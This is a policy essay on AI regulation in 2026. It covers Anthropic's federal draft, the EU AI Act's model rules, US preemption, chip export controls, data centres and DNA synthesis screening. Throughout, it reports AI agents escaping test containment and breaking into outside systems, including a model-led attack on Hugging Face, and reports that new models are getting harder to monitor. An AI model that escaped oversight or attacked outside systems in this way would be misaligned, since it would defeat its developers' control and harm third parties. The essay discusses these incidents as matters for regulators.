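Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself, which makes people suspicious. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A leaked draft of a presidential order, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed laws such as California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Trump argued nearly the opposite in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

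These texts put most of the cost on large companies and little or none on small ones, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that large companies want rules in order to burden small rivals.

Large developers more plausibly want weak rules that block stronger ones. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball defends a duty to publish safety plans partly because most frontier developers already write them. This makes the duty easy to meet, but it also means that the duty changes less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California adopted it, and both Anthropic's own draft and the FRONTIER Act would override parts of the state laws. Still, making a voluntary practice compulsory has some value, because a company then can't drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

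The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal is one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the proposal would cover more of the large developers' models. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic also added a duty to report when a model escapes containment and gets into outside systems, according to Cimino.

The June framework suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The draft bill lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and thezvi says it also lets developers choose their evaluators. Cimino says Anthropic is still working out how to prevent evaluator shopping.

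Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other leading developers had, but that it was "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House sponsors' June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless they narrowed its override of state laws.

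## Laws that regulate both models and uses

Lawmakers can regulate both AI models and their uses, as the EU does. A safety plan at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop a waterworks from letting a model set the chlorine dose with no limit on the pump. A rule for waterworks could require that limit, but it would not fix a flaw that training left in the model.

The argument for regulating both models and uses is that the developer and the deployer can each contribute something the other can't. The developer can retrain the model, which fixes a fault for every customer at once, including those who would never have noticed it. The deployer knows what the model is connected to and what happens when it is wrong.

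Suppose a model operates switches at electrical substations, and one in 10,000 of its commands is dangerous. The developer could cut that to one in 100,000 by retraining the model. The grid operator could achieve the same reduction by installing a separate check that blocks nine in ten dangerous commands. If they do both, only one command in a million is dangerous and gets through, provided the check doesn't tend to miss the same dangerous commands that the retraining misses.

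But if the developer relies on the operator's check while the operator relies on the retraining, the rate stays at one in 10,000. If the law requires both to run the same test, the second test adds expense but little new information.

Putting every duty on the developer wouldn't solve this. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a collection of legal definitions of AI published by Aspen Digital, point out that a developer can't predict every high-risk use of its model. It would probably have to train a separate model for each use it could predict, and those models would no longer be general-purpose.

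### How rules on models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as harmful manipulation and some kinds of social scoring. It allowed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, if companies managed the risks, checked their data, kept records and let people oversee the system. It placed no special duties on most other uses. The list of bans has since grown to include AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Grok had done. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

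ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had no single intended purpose, so it didn't fit this scheme. In Lenhart and colleagues' account of the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures about all such models. The member states' governments preferred a code of conduct because they feared that binding rules would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law took this tiered approach. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the act became law the following August.

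Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computing its training took.

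The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models lose their exemption at this level. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

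The act treats a risk as systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, a wording Lenhart and colleagues find vague. Much older software can also discriminate, for example, so it isn't clear whether a frontier developer has to treat discrimination as a systemic risk.

### Four months of enforcement

The duties on models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, order changes, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and use its formal powers if those talks aren't enough.

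So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

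The break-ins by AI agents then became the main test. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

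*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's official position was that it was still reading the replies, and it had not fined anyone.

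Any case would have to deal with the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the act doesn't cover testing, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that providers of systemic-risk models must also reduce the risks of developing them.

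The exemption seems to cover the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because the company never meant to release it. It is a weaker defence for Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, though it may matter whether each test took place before or after the model's release. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on models have the same gap as a rule that applies only once a product is sold.

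The AI Office also has few people for this work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises the fact that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power went into a model.

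Corrective orders may matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. For a company with $40 billion in yearly sales, all from one model, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion, and a 45-day halt could cost about four times as much.

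### When a modified model becomes a new one

Companies rarely use a general-purpose model unchanged. They *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own examples, or they add instructions, filters and tools. A law with separate duties for models and uses has to specify when these changes create a new model that the company is responsible for.

The act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms in the documents and papers they reviewed, but only 43 of a model. Under their definition, fine-tuning changes the model because it changes the trained parameters, while a new filter or set of instructions changes only the system.

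Regulatory action against an AI system may leave the underlying model unchanged. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned, but personal data may still have been embedded in the model.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document only its changes, and the first provider remains responsible for the original model.

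Training the model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 1.2 × 10^25. A start-up that used 10^22 operations to teach the model to read grid sensors would be far below that threshold. A rich competitor could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to make the same model better at hacking and would also stay below it, although a model trained from scratch with that much computing would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

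If the competitor couldn't estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines would instead use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the competitor would count as a provider. A company can therefore have more duties because it knows less about the model, which is hard to defend except as a way to supply a number when the real one is unknown.

A share of computing is also a poor guide to danger. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The guideline also doesn't count tools, even though, if Schneier is right, the ordinary code around a model provides much of its power. The argument for a high threshold is that a low one would treat thousands of small firms as model providers just for adjusting someone else's model for their customers. That seems a good reason to spare these firms most of the paperwork, but not to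 ignore a cheap change that removes a safeguard.

### One model in four products

Suppose four companies build products on that 400-billion-parameter model, and none of them changes it enough to become its provider. Whatever they build, the developer must document the model, have a copyright policy, summarize the training data, test for systemic risk, report incidents and maintain security. The table shows everyone else's obligations in the EU.

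| Product | Its maker | Its user | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Tell people they are talking to AI; mark what it generates | Label deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Hiring tool | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight | Have trained people oversee it, keep logs, tell staff and applicants | December 2027 |
| Power-grid controller | As for the hiring tool, if it is a safety component | Oversight and logs, plus the network security that utilities already owe | December 2027 |
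| Warehouse robot | Assess its safety under the Machinery Regulation | Follow workplace-safety law | January 2027, with AI-specific rules due in August 2028 |

The same law can require more of one user than another. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to assess how it might affect people's rights before using it, but a private factory usually wouldn't. The Commission published a draft form for this assessment in November.

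It is unclear whether the act treats the grid controller as high-risk. The act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, but only for safety components. The preamble describes these as systems that protect equipment or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A lawyer could therefore argue that an alarm monitoring the grid is high-risk but a controller that the grid can't run without is not. However, the act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure would endanger people or property, and that reading makes more sense for a controller that could cut off a hospital's power.

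Supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which supervises the developer, and national authorities, which supervise most products that other companies build on the model. If the developer also made the chatbot, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the chatbot. If a model fault blacked out a city, the developer, the maker of the controller and the grid operator might each have to report to a different authority.

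Even so, the act leaves a gap between its rules for models and its rules for uses. The developer's extra duties concern large-scale harm. If the model fails to respond to one stop command in a million, or ranks some applicants unfairly, the product's maker has to deal with the fault but can't retrain the original model. The developer must give the maker information about the model's abilities and limits, and the maker can complain to the Commission if the developer doesn't. But the act doesn't generally entitle the maker to have the fault fixed, so the maker would need a contract for that.

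The gap is wider when somebody gives a product a new purpose. An employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants may become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as a company that built a hiring tool. Lenhart and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a schoolteacher marks students' work with a language model, and it is unclear whether the teacher or the school would have to produce the documents. The company that sold the chatbot normally has to help the new provider, unless it clearly prohibited anyone from turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave a school responsible for software it cannot examine.

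### Models for Congress, uses for the states

The leading proposal in the United States, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would divide AI regulation between levels of government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Its safety rules for large developers later became the basis of the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would preempt, or displace, any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. States could still regulate the use and deployment of AI, and general laws and ordinary lawsuits would survive, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal duties on transparency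 and audits would lapse at the same time.

Trahan's office told Saxena that the preemption would cover a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Colorado's rules on automated decisions should survive because they concern use. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should also survive because it relies on general laws. But a state law requiring developers to monitor their hacking tests would almost certainly be preempted.

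The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a model as the set of parameter values that turns inputs into outputs, which is close to what Sun and colleagues propose. It also treats modification differently from the EU. A change is "substantial" if it alters how a developer deploys a frontier model, for example by releasing the weights or adding a feature, and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This test is closer to the real concern than the EU's threshold of a third of the computing, but a developer would have to judge the risk to know whether a new assessment was required.

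Even with a clear definition of a model, a court would still have to decide which laws regulate its development. Suppose Ohio banned the sale of household robots unless the model inside had passed a test for avoiding children. The law would regulate a product sold in Ohio, but it would also require the developer to train the model differently to pass. A similar split, between federal rules for vehicles and state rules for drivers, is already hard to apply to robotaxis. Under the draft, a state could keep robotaxis away from school buses, but it might not be able to require better training of the software that fails to stop for the buses.

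Two earlier moves by the White House did not make that distinction. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that an executive order can't block states. He was right that the order displaced no state law by itself, but it did lead the federal government to sue or threaten states. Four months after the order, the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado.

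The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework consists of nonbinding recommendations. Only the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have displaced state laws directly if Congress had passed it, and it would have added federal safety duties in return.

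### Whether Washington should override the states

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California required one training method and Texas forbade it, no single model could satisfy both. This argument is much weaker for laws that regulate uses, because a hospital in Denver can follow Colorado's rules without affecting anyone in Dallas.

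At a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, gave an example of conflicting requirements: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data that would let them do it. He added that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states.

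The existing frontier laws don't impose incompatible requirements. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Such differences are a nuisance, but they hardly justify removing the states' power to act. The case for federal preemption would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests or safeguards.

At the same debate Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued that states had stepped in because Congress hadn't, and that their experiments give Congress something to copy. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The draft divides responsibility in a fairly similar way, but he opposed its time limit. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The point has some force, since the break-ins at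 Hugging Face became public less than two months after the draft, and a state that wanted to respond with testing rules would have had to wait for Congress.

Congress has been wary of preempting state laws without offering anything in return. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some Democrats thought even the 2026 draft offered too little. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions criticism from the House Democrats' commission on AI and notes that the draft's duties wouldn't apply to most companies that only use AI.

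Another option is a federal *floor*, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan's latest summary of the FRONTIER Act, from 19 November, also calls for a floor, but the bill as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

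A federal floor would preserve stricter state laws, but also the differences that Schruers complains about. Somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. If the federal rule required a report within 72 hours of any escape from a test, and a state required one within 24 hours but only when someone was hurt, each would protect people better in some cases. The simplest answer would be to apply both, since a developer could obey both. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to settle the matter within a year.

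## Rules on chips, data centres and DNA orders

Any government that regulates AI models will have trouble seeing what happens inside a developer's computers. Chips, data centres and shipments of DNA are easier to inspect, so a government can regulate these physical inputs instead of the software.

People often discuss rules on chips, data centres and DNA orders together, but these rules have different aims. Controls on chips limit who can build powerful AI. Rules on data centres mostly limit local harms, such as higher electricity bills. Checks on DNA orders stop somebody who has a design for a virus from getting the material to make it.

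### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling chips. It argues that chips can be detected, counted and withheld from particular users, and that very few firms make them. Several of its 19 authors were at OpenAI at the time.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one building that uses so much power that it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a set of weights. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed. When the paper came out, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors used in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print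 their finest circuits.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The comparison has limits, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation scanners at ports can't detect them. A thief who steals a model's weights can also skip the training, which has no obvious nuclear equivalent.

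Governments could use chips to enforce other rules, for example by keeping a register of who owns the chips or by requiring companies that rent out computing to identify large customers. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run wouldn't solve it in time, and the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. Sastry and colleagues consider ways to switch chips off remotely, but warn that attackers might hijack the switch and governments might abuse it.

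Few rules on chips, data centres or DNA orders exist. The main ones are American export rules, introduced in October 2022 to keep the most advanced chips from China. They don't make AI safer to use. An American developer can still buy as many chips as it can afford, and no export rule would have required OpenAI to monitor the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Renting what you can't buy

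Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had advised that selling computing power wasn't an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user.

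An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty can also arise after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs authorisation for the change. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers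 if the seller files monthly reports.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about 13 months to do 10^25 operations and more than ten years to do 10^26. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't train a frontier model at one foreign data centre without somebody needing a licence.

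Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so dividing the chips between sites that share their work doesn't avoid the rule. A customer could still rent from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a model but much less so for running one.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved. The new rule tightens US control of hardware, but it also repeals a Biden-era regulation, never enforced, that would have controlled exports of some model weights.

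How strict a licence requirement is depends on the officials who grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS moved some chip exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The 150,000 approved for the internet company Tencent are about 200 times the number of H100s in the rental threshold. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

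### The chip bills in the defence package

Many members of Congress want to leave officials less room for such approvals. They are using the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, to carry three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Its updated text would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.
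- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants exported chips tagged so that officials can tell which country they go to.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three measures. Congress still has to pass the package, and President Trump has to sign it. The Korea Times reported in November that his administration had worked on the text with lawmakers without endorsing the measures (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

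### Smuggling, cheaper training and Huawei

A crate of chips passing through a port is harder to notice than ten thousand chips in one building. In November the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, after allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia B300 chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Tagging chips might make smuggling easier to detect, though the chip industry's association calls the required security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

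Cheaper training is a more basic problem, because a developer that needs fewer chips loses less when it can't buy them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, estimate how much a richer developer's extra computing is worth over time. They measure a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, and take a formula from earlier experiments:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

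Here C is the number of operations used in training. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each further increase lowers it by less.

One analysis compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as valuable. On these figures, the richer developer's advantage in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten. If this is right, withholding chips from a rival will matter less over time.

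The formula assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Models now do much of their learning by trial and error or from AI-generated material, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for these methods. In their real-world data, models that are cheap to run have caught up quickly with the best ones, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. A small difference in loss may also matter a lot when one AI is attacking a network that another is defending.

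Sastry and colleagues reply to the efficiency objection by distinguishing between reaching a fixed level of ability and holding the lead. Better methods let poorer developers reach last year's level, but as long as extra computing still helps, whoever has the most chips can build something better. On this view, chip controls mainly delay a rival from gaining a given ability, which gives others time to prepare. That seems a reasonable defence of the controls, provided others use that time.

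The controls also give rivals a reason to make their own chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions to keep the technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts so they could sell them free of the restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

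The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures don't prove that export controls caused the growth. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and demand for AI chips has risen everywhere. A count of chips also doesn't show how fast they are. If the controls are pushing China towards self-sufficiency, the obvious way to slow this is to restrict chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to replace than a chip design. The Match Act is meant to do this, but it depends on Dutch and Japanese companies giving up sales. ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

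### What a data centre costs its neighbours

Most people who object to data centres worry about their electricity bills or their wells, whatever they think of AI. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use roughly 945 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of electricity in the United States in 2023 and projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Both estimates include data centres used for purposes other than AI, such as storing photographs and streaming films.

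Data centres use less water than their reputation suggests. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly for cooling, which is less than half of what the country's public water systems withdraw in a single day. Generating their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. But national totals don't show the local effect, which can be large in a dry county where a new data centre would become the waterworks' biggest customer.

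Electricity bills can rise because utilities spread the cost of new equipment over all their customers. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on power lines and a generating plant for one data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, about $667 million is still unpaid. Split among 500,000 households, that comes to more than $1,300 each, before interest.

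Regulators can prevent this without stopping anyone from building. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms under which large new data centres served by one utility must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Several federal bills have similar aims. Crowell & Moring describe three:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Tell the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from data centres' energy and transmission costs; change federal permitting |
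| No Harm Data Centers Act | Make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Require disclosure of emissions, energy and water; tie tax benefits to efficiency |

The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the first of these, but had not yet considered amendments or held a final vote. None of the three is meant to reduce the amount of AI. For example, a data centre can be any size if it pays its full costs.

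### Slowing construction on purpose

Voters went further in November 2026, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results don't show whether people wanted quieter neighbourhoods, lower bills or less AI. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

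Slower construction is the goal for people who want to pause AI, but a side effect for a neighbour worried about noise, who would be just as satisfied with a better-insulated building. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly so that democracy could catch up with the technology.

Local land-use law protects a data centre's neighbours fairly well. A county can decide where the data centre goes, how loud its fans may be and when it may test its diesel generators. The county has less influence over electricity prices, which state and federal regulators control. If it refuses the data centre, the developer may build in the next county, where the same utility may supply the power and spread the cost over the same customers.

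Local land-use law is a poor tool for making AI safer. A planning board can't know which models a data centre will train, and refusing permission affects hospital records and film streaming as much as frontier AI. Developers can also build elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and developers built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where Chinese companies later rented chips.

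Even if local measures reduced the national total, the effect on frontier AI would probably be small. A leading developer left with a quarter less computing than it had planned would be about eleven weeks behind schedule, assuming its computing was due to grow fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have done. The delay might be shorter if the developer protected its most advanced training and cut other work. A national moratorium could have a larger effect, but that would be a decision about AI policy, and Congress should debate it as one rather than leave it to zoning votes about noise.

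### How a DNA supplier checks an order

A laboratory that wants a gene can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. A careful supplier first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses, so a match doesn't show bad intent, and someone has to find out whether the customer has a good reason for the order.

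Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups responded within a few years by developing software that suppliers could voluntarily use to screen DNA orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many large suppliers have used such software since. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening compulsory.

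On 5 November the White House issued a policy that does so for part of the market. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the standards institute NIST has verified
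- verify customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must generally block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

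Privately funded companies and individuals don't have to use certified suppliers. Bills in both chambers of Congress would help close that gap, but neither has become law. There is little binding law elsewhere either. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could still spread abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

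*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, presents three experts' reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that somebody could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that laboratories already own many benchtop machines that the policy doesn't cover. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

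### Does a bottleneck work whichever model is used?

A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed it with Claude, a model downloaded from China or a textbook. This gives screening a large advantage over safeguards inside a model, which don't stop anyone from using a rival model without them. Screening is also the clearest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to defend the point of attack. Suppliers carry the burden, so developers can go on building models that help honest biologists.

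How well screening protects against misuse depends on which supplier a criminal chooses. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and want 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and each of those had a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, someone who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid being caught at all. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that keep criminals uncertain about which suppliers are lax. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so American rules alone can't do this.

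How well screening works also depends partly on AI models, since a better model may design something the software doesn't recognise. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. That is encouraging, but the companies will have to keep finding and fixing such gaps as models improve.

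A would-be attacker faces obstacles besides getting DNA. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions an analysis of a 2025 experiment in which novices did laboratory work using language models that often gave them wrong advice. Newer models may give better advice, so the need to have DNA physically delivered is probably a more durable safeguard than the models' errors. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA without ordering it made from scratch, and she wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural diseases.

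Many other threats have no similar bottleneck. An agent that breaks into a waterworks doesn't have to order anything. It needs chips to run on, but not many. The 1,200 agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack might have used about 10^21 operations in all. About 110 H100s could do that in a day at a tenth of their top speed, well below the 758 at which the new export rule starts to apply. The agents could also run on computers they had broken into.

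A mechanical limit on the chlorine pump would still protect the waterworks' customers, but there is no equivalent equipment to limit when a model clones someone's voice to defraud their parents or copies a hospital's patient records.
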